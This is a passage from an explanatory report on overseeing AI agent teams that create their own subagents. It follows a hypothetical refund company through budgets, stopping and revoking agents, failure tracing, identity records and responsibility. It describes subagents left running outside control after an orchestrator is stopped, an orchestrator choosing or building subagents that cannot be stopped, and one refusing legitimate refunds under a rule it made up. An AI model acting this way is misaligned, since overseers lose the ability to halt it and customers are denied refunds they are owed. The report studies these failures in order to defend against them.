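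L3M reduces the number of requests that reach a person by having a second model review risky calls. If the reviewer objects, the agent can withdraw the call, use a safer tool or defend its choice, and a person decides only if the two still disagree. In tests on Terminal-Bench that applied this to command-line calls, only 2.4% of reviewed calls reached that stage, so the arrangement would rarely interrupt anyone. Agents switched to a safer tool in about 6% of reviewed calls. The review added about 85% more model calls per attempt and made no clear difference to how many tasks the agents solved. The tests don't show whether the reviewer catches dangerous calls, because Terminal-Bench measures whether agents finish their tasks, not how they respond to attacks.

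A grant that is too narrow causes trouble only once the work is under way. A rehearsal with old claims would also show which permissions are missing, so that they can be added before the real work starts.

### Few schemes have been tested in use

The evidence for these systems varies, and none of it comes from a large team doing real work for a company:

| | Muruaga's model | AESP | L3M |
|---|---|---|---|
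| What a budget limits | Six ceilings, including irreversible effects and computing cost | Money, separately for each currency | Number of model calls |
| Protection against siblings overspending together | Not covered by the proof | Shares reserved from the parent | Shares lent by the parent |
| Who approves a new subagent | Software | A person | Software |
| Evidence so far | Proofs on paper; simulated attacks and tasks | 208 software tests; no experimental results | Proofs checked by computer; 37 benchmark tasks |

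Muruaga prepared a separate set of rules for each test domain, so the results show what the model can do with well-chosen rules. A company would have to write its own rules and might leave something out. Wang has planned an experiment with 1,500 artificial payment requests but hasn't reported results. In it, AESP should block at least 90% of the unauthorised requests and hold up at most 5% of the legitimate ones.

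The wider literature is at a similar stage. Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of security mechanisms against seven requirements. Credentials designed to reduce authority as it passes from agent to agent were between a concept and a prototype. At best, a family partly limited what agents can learn by combining information that each is allowed to see. The four payment agents pose a similar problem. Each claim reader may see the details of only 30 customers, but an orchestrator that collects all their reports could build up a picture of all 1,200. Two of the researchers assigned the ratings, which cover only the work they reviewed, so a company may have a better system that it hasn't published.

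Supporters can reply that many of the components are well tested. For example, macaroons, introduced in 2014, are credentials that a holder can restrict further before passing them on, and the survey lists them as in operational use. But such components have not been tested in combination for agents that software creates during a run, with tasks described in ordinary language.

The refund company can get some of this protection without any of these systems. It could put $60,000 in a separate account and give only the payment agents access to it. The payment service would then enforce the total, even if the orchestrator gave every agent a limit of $60,000. If the company instead used four accounts of $15,000, each with its own credential, the service would also enforce each agent's share, and the company could block one agent's payments without affecting the others. The agents could still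 send all of the money to the wrong customers.

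## Can a person stop a system that keeps creating agents?

Suppose halfway through the afternoon, staff notice the payment agents refunding the full price of orders that customers only partly returned. To stop the team, the company has to find every running agent, reach each one and keep new ones from starting. It also has to leave the payment service and the order records in a state staff can work from. If someone ends the four payment agents but not the orchestrator, the orchestrator may treat the missing agents as a fault and start four more.

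Ending only the orchestrator can be worse. Reid and colleagues describe a failure in which someone terminates a supervising agent and leaves orphaned subagents, which keep running unseen and outside anyone's control. The orchestrator may have held the only list of these agents, so ending it can also remove the easiest way to find them.

Looking for running programs can miss agents too. In *Prime Agent* (2026), the agents' sessions belong to a background program, so they keep running after someone closes the window that started them. In L3M, the Amazon software described by Eisenach and colleagues, an idle agent has no running program, but a background program restarts it when a message arrives or a timer goes off. Someone who ended every visible agent could find agents running again an hour later.

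### Signals, expiry and revocation

The most direct remedy is a stop signal that each agent's software passes to the agents below it. Under L3M's rules, retiring an agent also retires all its descendants, starting with the deepest, and deletes each agent's grant so that nothing can run as that agent again. This order ensures that no subagent outlives its parent, but something has to prevent the parent from starting replacements while its subagents are being retired. The shutdown procedure proposed in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore begins by blocking new grants under the authority that the company wants to withdraw.

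A signal can fail to reach a subagent, for instance because its computer has lost its connection, but a time limit works without one. *AnovaX* (2026), a voice assistant that starts an agent for each step of a command, gives every agent at most 60 seconds and checks twice a second for overdue ones. That limit suits an assistant that types text and presses keys, but a claim reader with 30 claims needs much longer. If the refund company set the limit at four hours, an orphaned reader could keep working for most of the afternoon.

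The limit can be much shorter if the parent has to keep renewing it. In the system proposed by Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, a parent agent regularly issues a signed "heartbeat", and a subagent must present a recent one whenever it uses a service. The service checks the heartbeat with its own clock and a stored key, so it doesn't need to contact anyone. After the parent stops, its subagents lose access within

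W + h + ε

where W is the oldest heartbeat the service accepts, h is the time between heartbeats and ε allows for differences between clocks. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds, Deochake puts the worst case at 40 seconds. An ordinary access token may stay valid for an hour, which is 90 times as long. If the refund team makes 1,200 payments evenly over four hours, at an average of $50, the payment agents could send another 300 payments ($15,000) in an hour but only three or four in 40 seconds.

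Deochake also tested the system on agents running on GPT-4o-mini. In a four-level team of 49 agents, about the size of the refund team, every agent lost access within the calculated limit. The checks slowed tool calls by 0.71%. This is fairly direct evidence that software can cut off a whole team, but the agents may keep running and can still do anything that doesn't require a heartbeat. A network fault that delays heartbeats would also cut off a healthy team. Someone still has to notice the problem and stop the parent.

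A company can also revoke grants directly. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic "circuit breakers" that cancel active credentials along the whole delegation chain when a monitor flags suspicious behaviour. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), delegation records include an expiry and the longest acceptable delay, because revocation may not reach a disconnected task immediately.

Revoking everything below an agent can stop work that another team still needs if teams share agents. Suppose the refund team and the accounts department both use an agent that checks bank details. *VERA* (2026) would revoke only the link from the refund team, and the agent would keep working for the accounts department. A company that revokes several links has to calculate their combined effect, because the bank-details agent still has a valid source of authority after losing either link, but not after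 losing both. Zhu and Wang add that an agent that keeps working must explicitly switch to its other source of authority. Otherwise, it could finish the cancelled refund work using the accounts department's permission.

### When has a team really stopped?

A system can report a successful stop while work continues elsewhere. In an example from Zhu and Wang, an agent has put a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The person in charge then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes its credential and sees the local program exit. A remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a transaction.

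The proposed solution is to put a "fence" at each outside service, which from then on rejects anything that relies on the withdrawn authority. The procedure also accounts for messages in transit, because two services can each report an empty queue while a message is travelling between them. Its result is "stopped", "not stopped" or "indeterminate". If a service can't report or block what is still pending, the result stays indeterminate, no matter how long anyone waits.

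Zhu and Wang tested this in small simulations without real providers. A scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and one that only withdrew its authority, but not in the two runs that also used fences. These results support the logic of the method, but they don't show how many real payment or email services would install such a fence.

### How stopping works in current software

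Claude Code makes it fairly easy to see when a stop is incomplete. According to Anthropic's documentation, a stopped workflow stays in the task panel while any of its agents' processes are still running, and stopping it again sends those processes another signal. Claude Code also blocks the workflow from relaunching until those processes have exited, so two copies of the same agents can't run at the same time.

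Switching workflows off, even for the whole organisation, is a much weaker measure because it prevents new runs but doesn't stop one already in progress. Someone still has to stop that run, and the switch removes the `/workflows` screen, one of the two places where a user can do so.

Stopping is less reliable in the open-source frameworks that many companies use to build their own agents. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six of them, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, using small programs without a language model. In all six, an action could take effect after the framework had reported that the run was cancelled. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when a tool ran on a separate thread (a part of the program that runs alongside the rest), which the framework didn't interrupt. A user of one of these frameworks, LlamaIndex, had independently reported that a cancelled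 workflow ran to completion.

Pausing for approval failed in a similar way. Five of the frameworks can ask a person to approve an action, but all five let a parallel action in the same step run while the person was deciding. For example, an agent could email a customer that a large refund was on its way while a person was still deciding whether to approve it, and rejecting the refund would not recall the email.

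Khan then connected live models to LangGraph and gave them tasks likely to trigger this problem. An action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate depended heavily on whether the model requested several actions at once. It was 44% for GPT-4o, 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for a DeepSeek model. On a standard customer-service benchmark, models mostly made changes one at a time, which suggests the failure is less common in ordinary work.

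Khan routed every action through a separate program called SoundGate, which holds each action until a person decides and blocks it if the run is cancelled. None of the 1,200 runs had an early action. SoundGate works only if agents cannot bypass it. The refund company could get similar protection by having the payment service itself refuse payments after a stop.

### Stopping halfway through the refunds

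Suppose someone stops the system when the agents have paid 600 of the 1,200 claims and are partway through paying four more. How much the company can reverse depends on how far each claim has got.

| What the agents have done | Can the company reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Approved a claim but not paid it | There is no payment to reverse |
| Marked an order as refunded | Yes, by restoring the old record |
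| Scheduled a payment for later | Usually, until the payment goes out |
| Paid the customer | Only by recovering the money, which may fail |
| Emailed the customer | No, but it can send a correction |

The four payments in progress are the hardest to deal with. If an agent sends a payment and stops before recording it, the claim looks unpaid, and the next agent may pay it again. If the agent records the payment first and stops before sending it, the claim looks paid and the customer gets nothing. L3M saves each planned action before starting it, but Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that an action and the record of its result are still separate operations. If the system crashes between the two, someone has to check with the outside service whether the action went through, or be able to repeat the request safely.

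Restarting the team can cause hundreds of wrong payments, in addition to the four that were already uncertain. When a user relaunches a stopped workflow in Claude Code, agents that had finished return their saved results, but those that were still running start over. Suppose each of the four payment agents had paid 150 of its 300 claims, leaving $30,000 of the $60,000 budget. If the restarted agents begin at the top of their lists without checking the order records, they pay the same 600 customers again. That uses up the remaining money, so the other 600 customers get nothing.

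Stopping a single agent can cause a similar problem, because Claude Code counts that agent as failed. On relaunch, that agent runs again, along with every agent the program started after it, even those that had finished. Repeating work is usually harmless when agents read files, but it's dangerous when they send money.

The payment service can prevent double payments if every request carries an identifier based on the claim number. The service then refuses a second payment with the same identifier, whichever agent sends it. The identifier must stay the same from run to run, because if a restarted agent created a new one, the service could pay the same claim twice.

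OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), published before teams of agents were common, recommended that users always be able to shut an agent down in an orderly way, or to halt one kind of action, for example by withdrawing the agent's financial credentials. It also recommended preparing a fallback for agents stopped partway through a task, such as one that has invited only some of the people to a meeting.

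For the refund company, a good fallback would block new payments, let the four in progress finish, and then compare the order records with the payment service's list. That might let four more wrong payments through, but staff would know exactly who had been paid. Tomašev and colleagues would base the response on reversibility. Software could automatically reassign a failed task that is easy to undo, but an irreversible, high-stakes failure would require immediate termination or a person's decision. Immediate termination makes sense when each further action does serious harm. Here, with payments averaging $50, it would probably cause more trouble than it prevented.

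### Holding actions back and undoing them

An action is easy to cancel before it affects anything outside the company. *Cordon* (2026) therefore has agents prepare outside actions without carrying them out. It releases them only if they fit the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy, and if it can still restore the local files and data. If someone stops the task before the actions are released, they never happen, and *Cordon* undoes the local changes.

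The refund agents could prepare payments in batches of 100 and release each batch only after staff check it. If staff notice a fault, no money from that batch is lost, though earlier batches may already have gone out. Smaller batches put less money at risk but require more checks, and customers have to wait for each release.

*Atomix* (2026) shows why one rule won't suit every action. An agent booking a trip may place a refundable hold on a flight, reserve a hotel room with a cancellation fee, and send a confirmation email that it can't take back. The flight hold can safely go first, but the email should wait until the rest of the booking is settled.

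Once an action has taken effect outside the company, the remaining option is compensation, a second action that offsets the first, such as asking the recipient to return an overpayment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires developers to specify a compensating action in advance for each action with outside effects, but acknowledges that some actions have none. It also warns that compensation gets harder when several agents' actions overlap. If one payment agent has issued a refund and another has used the updated balance, reversing the refund affects both agents' work.

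Asking a language model to work out the compensation during a failure is risky. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on prompts to find each tool's compensating action, because the model may invent one. Staff could easily write the procedure for refunds beforehand.

Compensation also requires authority, which the payment agents lose when the company revokes their grants. Restoring those grants so that the agents could correct their own mistakes would defeat the purpose of the stop. *Agent libOS* (2026) treats any compensation as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation. The refund company could give that authority to a member of staff, or to a small program that can cancel payments but can't make them.

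There is little research on this problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. None of the works it classified measured how well a system could undo external actions after the agent's authority had lapsed.

### Will the agents it creates also accept a stop?

A more basic question than how to reach the subagents is whether a system that accepts being stopped will create other systems that do. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) raised this question in *Corrigibility*, long before language models could write agents. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its developers' attempts to correct it or shut it down, even when its other goals give it a reason to resist. One of their conditions is that the system must preserve its developers' ability to do this as it creates new systems, so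 it may create only corrigible agents.

A system that lets people stop it won't necessarily build agents that do the same. The researchers illustrate this with a system that has a shutdown button. It tries to maximise one score, N, until someone presses the button, and then a different score, S, which rewards shutting down. The system has a reason to keep people away from the button if N usually offers more, or to get the button pressed if S offers more.

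One proposed repair adds a compensation to S that makes the two outcomes equally attractive:

θ = E[N | not pressed] − E[S | pressed]

Here E means the expected value, given what the system does before anyone might press the button. If p is the probability of a press, the system's total expected score is

(1 − p) · E[N | not pressed] + p · (E[S | pressed] + θ) = E[N | not pressed]

The probability p no longer appears, so the system gains nothing by preventing or causing a button press. It shuts down as intended when someone presses the button, but until then it plans as if nobody ever will.

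Suppose this system is choosing subagents to process refunds. Subagents with a working stop function would process 99 claims an hour, and those without one would process 100. The system prefers the subagents without a stop function, even if someone will almost certainly press the button, because only the outcome in which nobody presses it counts. Adding a large penalty to S for leaving subagents running wouldn't help, because θ cancels the penalty. The original system would still obey the button, but it might no longer be able to stop the subagents. Soares and colleagues examined several such proposals and found none that met all their conditions.

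Today's orchestrators don't calculate scores this way, so the result doesn't mean that they will build unstoppable subagents. But an orchestrator can create the same gap by leaving the stop procedure out of a subagent's instructions. This is a realistic concern because, in experiments by Shen and colleagues, limits tended to disappear when a manager agent divided up the work.

L3M's retirement rule and Deochake's heartbeats avoid much of the problem because they don't depend on what the orchestrator writes or how the subagent behaves. But they cover only agents created inside the system that enforces them. If the orchestrator can also rent a server and start an agent there with a separate account, the company may not be able to stop that agent by deleting a grant or withholding a heartbeat. To be able to stop every agent, the company has to control where the orchestrator can create agents,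 as well as what those agents are allowed to do.

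## How can a failure be traced in a team that no person designed?

Once staff have stopped the refund team, they need to find out why it overpaid. Suppose a customer bought two jackets for $300, returned one and received $300 instead of $150. The claim reader misread the form and recorded both jackets as returned. Its instructions left out the company's rule that a refund must match the warehouse's list of returned goods. The program then passed the decision to a payment agent without requesting a review.

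A complete trace would show what happened, but not which step caused the overpayment, because correcting any one of the three faults would have prevented it. It also wouldn't settle whether to blame the design or its execution, since the reader made a mistake in its task and the design lacked a rule and a check. If a colleague had designed the team, staff could ask why the rule was missing. Here the orchestrator wrote both the instructions and the program, so staff depend on the records.

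### Sorting failures into types

The simplest way to diagnose a failure is to read the trace and label what went wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a standard set of labels called MAST, based on a close study of 150 traces. MAST has 14 types of failure in three categories. System design issues include agents that depart from their assigned role and runs with no clear stopping condition. Inter-agent misalignment covers poor coordination, such as an agent ignoring another's input. Task verification covers missing or incorrect checks of the work. The researchers then used a language model to label more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks for building teams of agents.

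Expert annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 means that the annotators agreed 94% of the time. The model judge's agreement with people was somewhat lower, at 0.77.

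These figures show that people can apply the labels consistently, but not that a labelled fault caused the failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that MAST's verification failures are also common in successful runs. The refund team likewise made hundreds of correct payments without a check. Cemri and colleagues did test some causes by changing a team's design, and two such changes improved results by 9.4% and 15.6%. This is good evidence that design matters overall, but it can't explain an individual overpayment.

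### Finding the step that caused the failure

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests for a more precise diagnosis, which identifies the agent responsible for a failure and the step where it made the decisive error. The decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would have led to success. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's two parts. One has 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team that people designed, and the other 126 failed runs of teams that a program called CaptainAgent put together. Experts discussed each run over several rounds until they agreed on the diagnosis.

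Liao and colleagues' method starts at the visible failure and works backwards through the steps that supplied information to it. A model marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where they corrected it. The method also checks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. It narrows the possible causes to at most four, then uses the model to estimate whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

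*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal signals instead of its written judgement. It feeds the trace to a 27-billion-parameter model and records the model's internal activity at each step. A small network, trained on 1,044 successful and 1,496 failed runs, then ranks the steps by how likely each is to have caused the failure.

The results below show how often each method named the right agent or step, in percent:

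| Method | Agent, hand-built teams | Step, hand-built teams | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| A model reads the whole trace at once | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Jin and colleagues | Not reported | 33.3 | Not reported | 45.4 |

Giving a model the whole trace was barely better than guessing at finding the step that caused the failure in hand-built teams, and slightly worse in generated ones. Newer models do better. In tests by Jin and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna found the step in 27–32% of the generated teams' runs and 18–19% of the hand-built teams' runs, depending on how it read the trace. But even the best methods in the table missed the step at least half the time.

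Methods find the responsible agent much more often than the faulty step, but that can be misleading. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-built teams' runs but found the right step in only 6.9%, so it often picked the right agent but the wrong step. Naming one claim reader would also help the refund company little if all 40 readers had the same faulty instructions.

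The benchmark's answers are also open to dispute, because they come from expert judgement and nobody re-ran the systems to confirm them. In the jacket case, the "earliest step" rule points to the step where the orchestrator wrote the instructions. Another expert could reasonably choose the reader's mistake, which turned a gap in the instructions into a wrong payment.

*Who&When Pro*, a later benchmark, avoids this problem by creating failures with known causes. Its software exactly replays the beginning of a successful run, then inserts one error. This produced 12,326 failed runs. Jin and colleagues trained their method on part of the text-only runs and found the inserted error in 91.4% of the rest, compared with 63.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna. On TraceElephant, another set of failed runs, their method found the cause in only 35.7% of CaptainAgent's runs and 27.0% of Magentic-One's. Training on the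 same kind of planted error probably explains much of the 91.4%, and a company can't count on similar accuracy when its own agents fail.

A shortlist of possible causes may be more useful than a single answer. For CaptainAgent's runs in TraceElephant, the method's top five candidates included the actual cause 78.0% of the time. But these runs had few steps, so five random guesses would also have included it fairly often.

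### Running the system again with one change

Staff can test a suspected cause by returning to the point just before it, changing one thing and letting the agents continue. If they add the warehouse rule to the reader's instructions and the customer now gets $150, that is much better evidence of the cause than a judge's opinion of the trace.

This takes a lot of computing because, as *CausalFlow* (2026) explains, changing one action means rerunning every later one. If the jacket claim took 25 actions, the company would have to run 25 + 24 + … + 1 = 325 actions to test a change to each one. Running each test 20 times would bring the total to 6,500 actions to explain one $150 mistake, so it makes sense to have a model read the trace first and pick a few likely causes to test.

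Another way to save computing is to re-run many failures once and train a model on the results. *AgenTracer* (2026) trains a model with 8 billion parameters on replayed runs and planted faults. The trained model then reads a trace without re-running anything. In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, it found the step that caused the failure in 37.3% of the generated teams' runs on Who&When and 20.7% of the hand-built teams' runs.

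#### When the agents answer differently each time

A single re-run proves little, because the reader might read the form correctly the second time even if nothing has changed. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore samples a step repeatedly from the same model and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. The number of runs needed depends on how often the failure occurs. If the original instructions lead to an overpayment in 60% of runs and the corrected ones in 10%, 20 runs of each would usually reveal the difference. If the rates are 5% and 1%, the company would need about 280 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

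*Causal Agent Replay* can also divide responsibility among steps that interact, using a calculation called the Shapley value. It averages the difference each correction makes across every order in which someone could correct the faults. In the jacket case, the first correction prevents the overpayment, whichever fault it fixes, and the other two then change nothing. Each fault comes first in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a third of the responsibility. The company can't tell from these equal shares what to repair. Adding the rule would protect every customer who returns part of an order, while correcting the reader's mistake would help with only one claim. The method has so far been validated only on artificial cases where the true cause was known.

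#### When the saved state is incomplete

Re-running also requires an accurate copy of the system as it was just before the error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states from a test environment in which tools failed at random. They used a fixed procedure to continue each run so that a model's randomness would not affect the result. The restored runs differed from the originals in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

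The researchers hadn't saved the system's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when tools failed. The copies still looked perfect, because they were identical to the saved state and runs restored from the same copy agreed with one another. Once the researchers saved the position too, every restored run matched the original. The final grade was the same in all cases, so checking only the outcome would not have revealed the problem.

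Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to measure how closely an unchanged re-run matches the original before they draw conclusions from a changed one. They found no such measurement reported for any of the re-running methods they examined. An exact match may be impossible when the model runs on a provider's computers, in which case the company has to compare many runs of each version.

The refund company would also have to switch off real payments and restore its order records. Otherwise, the agents in the new run could see that the customer already has the money and refuse the claim for that reason.

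### Separating the design from its execution

*MetaAgent-X* runs each design several times during training to separate bad designs from bad execution. The refund company can already make a similar comparison, because 40 readers worked from the same instructions. Staff could pull all the claims in which customers returned only part of an order. If nearly every reader overpaid those customers, the fault is probably in what the readers share. If only one did, that reader probably made a mistake.

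The readers also share a model, which might misread this form whatever its instructions say. To find out whether the instructions or the model caused the misreading, staff could run the same claims with better instructions and the same model, then with the old instructions and a different model. Even if the misreading were a rare accident, the missing check would still be a design fault, because a payment system should be designed to allow for occasional mistakes.

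Some failures have no faulty step. In the simulated company that Ma and colleagues studied, each service agent stayed within its own compensation limit, but together the agents exceeded the company's overall limit. The fault lay in the workflow, which didn't keep their combined payments within that limit, so looking for one agent to blame would be pointless. For this kind of failure, Ma and colleagues require an investigator to show where the agents' work came together, how that contributed to the violation and which rule the team broke, citing the steps that support each point. If the record doesn't contain enough evidence to decide, the case stays unassessed.

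Their automatic auditor follows a similar standard. It counts a finding as supported only if the steps cited exist and establish the violation, and it treats anything weaker as a lead. A company that uses a model to investigate failures would benefit from copying this rule, because models often pick the wrong step.

### What the record has to contain

All of this depends on records that outlast the agents. When L3M retires an agent, for example, it deletes the agent's grant, so an investigator needs a copy of the grant kept somewhere else. For each generated agent, the company should keep at least the following:

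| Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Parent agent | Who passed on the work, and which other agents have the same parent |
| Instructions and material supplied | Whether the rule was missing or the reader ignored it |
| Model version and settings | Whether a re-run uses the same model |
| Tools, calls and results | Whether the reader looked at the warehouse list, and what it found |
| Grant | Whether the agent stayed within its limits |
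| Design version | Which other runs may have the same fault |
| Approval | Who approved the launch, when, and what they saw |

The design version matters because a method's name doesn't identify the team it produced. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) notes that methods for adapting a team automatically can produce different structures depending on training data and chance. If the company records only the orchestrator's name and the date, it may be unable to tell which of several teams overpaid.

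The approval entry needs to record which program the person approved and what they were shown, as well as their name. In Claude Code's auto mode, a user's "Yes" to one workflow also covers later ones, so the person on record may have approved a different program weeks earlier. Even someone who approved the program that ran may have seen only a list of its phases.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish two graphs that a company has to record. The delegation graph shows who gave authority to whom, and the provenance graph shows where information came from and where it went. In the jacket case, the delegation graph looks fine because the company authorised the orchestrator, which authorised the payment agent. The provenance graph shows that the $300 came from the reader's decision, which came from the customer's form, with no link to the warehouse list. An investigator who sees that gap is close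 to finding the missing rule. The provenance graph would also help if a customer had hidden an instruction in the form, because the delegation graph would look fine then too.

Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human principal, limit it to what that person delegated and contest it afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably allow all of this from beginning to end.

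### Identifiers and signed delegation

A record that refers to "reader 17" is ambiguous if tomorrow's team also has a reader 17. Each agent needs an identifier of its own, and outside services need a way to check it. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose an identity system with four layers:

- An algorithmic fingerprint ties the agent to a particular model through a code calculated from that model.
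- A behavioural fingerprint compares the agent's performance over time with what the declared model should produce, which may reveal that someone has swapped the model.
- A cryptographic identifier belongs to whoever holds a matching secret key, so the agent can sign its messages and others can check the signature.
- A signed delegation record links the agent's actions to a person and expires after a set time.

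With such a system, a payment agent would sign its request for the $300. The payment service would check the signature and confirm that the company had authorised this agent to make refunds that day. In a later dispute, the company couldn't easily deny having authorised the agent. Ramil and colleagues prove that their scheme detects tampering, resists impersonation and enforces time limits, if the underlying cryptography and their other assumptions hold.

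For short-lived agents in a generated team, the identifier and the delegation record are the most useful layers. All 40 readers run on the same model, so the algorithmic fingerprint can't distinguish them. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't calculate that fingerprint itself and has to trust the provider's answer. The behavioural fingerprint requires a history, and an agent that reads 30 claims and disappears has almost no history, so this layer would suit a long-lived orchestrator better.

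A valid signature also doesn't show that the person named in the delegation record understood the plan. In the jacket case, the customer would still have received $150 too much even if every signature were genuine. Whether the named person is legally responsible is a separate question.

### What tracing costs

Text records take up little storage. If each of the refund team's 30,000 actions leaves 20 kilobytes of text, the whole afternoon takes up 600 megabytes. Copies that allow a re-run are much larger. If each copy is 100 megabytes, saving one before every action would take 3 terabytes. The company could save copies only before payments and other consequential steps, but then it would have to re-run more of the work to reach an error that occurred between copies.

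Privacy is a harder problem, because a useful trace contains customers' names, bank details and complaints. Keeping it for years creates a new collection of sensitive data that someone could steal or misuse. The company could store the details separately, restrict access and delete them after the deadline for appeals. It could also keep a digest, a short code calculated from the full record, so that anyone with a copy of the record can check that nobody has altered it. But once the company deletes the details, nobody can use the digest to find out why a customer received the wrong amount.

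The public registry system that Ramil and colleagues propose would typically keep identifiers on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose entries are very hard to change. That protects the identifiers from tampering, but it makes the ledger a bad place to store customer information. Permanent identifiers could also let outsiders follow one agent's activity across many services. Using a new identifier for each task would reduce this risk, but the company would need a private list of which agent each identifier belonged to so that it could still trace failures.

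Software can copy and retire agents within seconds, so an agent might finish before a central office could register it. Ramil and colleagues avoid this problem with identifiers that don't need a central registrar. The software that starts an agent should write the first entry in the agent's record before the agent does anything. If the agent had to create its own record, it could crash in its first second and leave no evidence that it had existed.

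Records are hardest to piece together when a delegation chain crosses between organisations. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems where several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. Suppose the refund company's reader had asked a courier's agent whether both jackets came back, and the courier's agent had wrongly said yes. The company's record would contain only the answer. The instructions, model and data behind it would be in the courier's records, if the courier kept any.

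Existing ways of classifying failures don't fully cover this situation. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) presents a taxonomy for agents that keep their information private and work for different principals. Several MAST labels, such as loss of the conversation history, depend on a shared process that these agents don't have. The new taxonomy also includes failures with no MAST equivalent, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed capability.

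A signature would at least prove that the answer came from the courier's agent. To learn why the answer was wrong, the refund company needs an agreement that requires the courier to keep its part of the trace and disclose it in a dispute. Such an agreement is realistic between regular business partners, but in an open environment the other agent may belong to someone the company has never dealt with. Reid and colleagues say that standards for agent identity are also still missing. Without an agreement or a reliable identity, the company can trace the overpayment only as far back as the last message it received.

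## Who is responsible for harm done by an agent that no person designed?

Even a complete trace may lead back to an instruction that no person chose. In the refund case, the orchestrator wrote "Reject any claim without an original receipt", no person read it, and the claim readers refused 60 customers who had sent card statements. Those customers want their money, and some will also want to know whose fault it was. The company may owe them the money even if no one deserves the blame.

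### The argument that nobody is to blame

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that no person can fairly be held responsible for the harm some machines cause. He was writing about machines that learn, long before language models, but he also considered software that writes other software. In that case, he thought, the programmer loses even the little control that remains when a machine only adjusts its own settings.

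With ordinary machines, Matthias explains, the operating manual settles the matter. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who runs it on those terms accepts responsibility for the results. If someone burns down their house with a candle, that is their own fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer has to answer for it. A machine that changes its own behaviour has no manual of this kind. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

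1. A person is to blame for a result only if they had enough control over its cause and knew the relevant facts.
2. When the machine acted, no person had that control or that knowledge.
3. The machine itself is not something people can blame.
4. So nobody is to blame.

Matthias leaves the third premise mostly implicit and argues mainly for the second, with examples such as a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it couldn't have predicted or prevented this particular wait. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors. Matthias considers it unrealistic to give up such machines and concludes that society needs a new way to deal with the gap.

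The refund case seems to fit, because nobody at the company, the orchestrator's maker or the model's developer wrote the rule about receipts or knew it existed.

### What people did decide

The usual reply to the second premise is that people can be responsible for the harm even though nobody controlled the sentence, because they controlled much of what came before it. The company's staff let the orchestrator write instructions and start agents, and they chose a permission mode that didn't require anyone to read the result. If the design had come from a search, someone would also have picked the evaluation function. Similarly, people blame a driver who falls asleep and crashes for driving while exhausted, even though the driver had no control over the car at the moment of the crash.

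This reply works only if someone could have foreseen the harm at the earlier point, and a lot depends on how precisely. Nobody could have predicted that exact rule, but anyone who thought about it could have predicted that the instructions for one of the 44 agents might misstate the refund policy. Matthias mentions this more general kind of knowledge and dismisses it. He writes that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee that the next one will, so it doesn't help settle who is responsible.

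That seems too quick. A hospital that knows one in a hundred of its injections contains the wrong dose, and checks none of them, can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which patient would get it. Statistical knowledge is enough to make a person responsible for taking precautions, at least when they are easy to take. In the refund case, about an hour with the program would probably have exposed the rule.

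The reply is weaker when a sensible precaution would have failed. A careful reviewer would probably have approved AFlow's three-draft workflow before anyone had measured how many refusals it removed. Now that Shao and colleagues have published the measurement, a company that runs such a search without testing refusals has much less of an excuse. The gap Matthias described shrinks as people learn how these systems fail, but some failures will always be new, and his conclusion may well be right for those.

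Even if no one were to blame, it wouldn't follow that the victims should bear the loss. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap he describes look wider than it is. People and companies often have to pay without being to blame. The refund company, for instance, owes 60 customers a refund under its own policy, however careful its staff were.

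### Blame that falls on the nearest person

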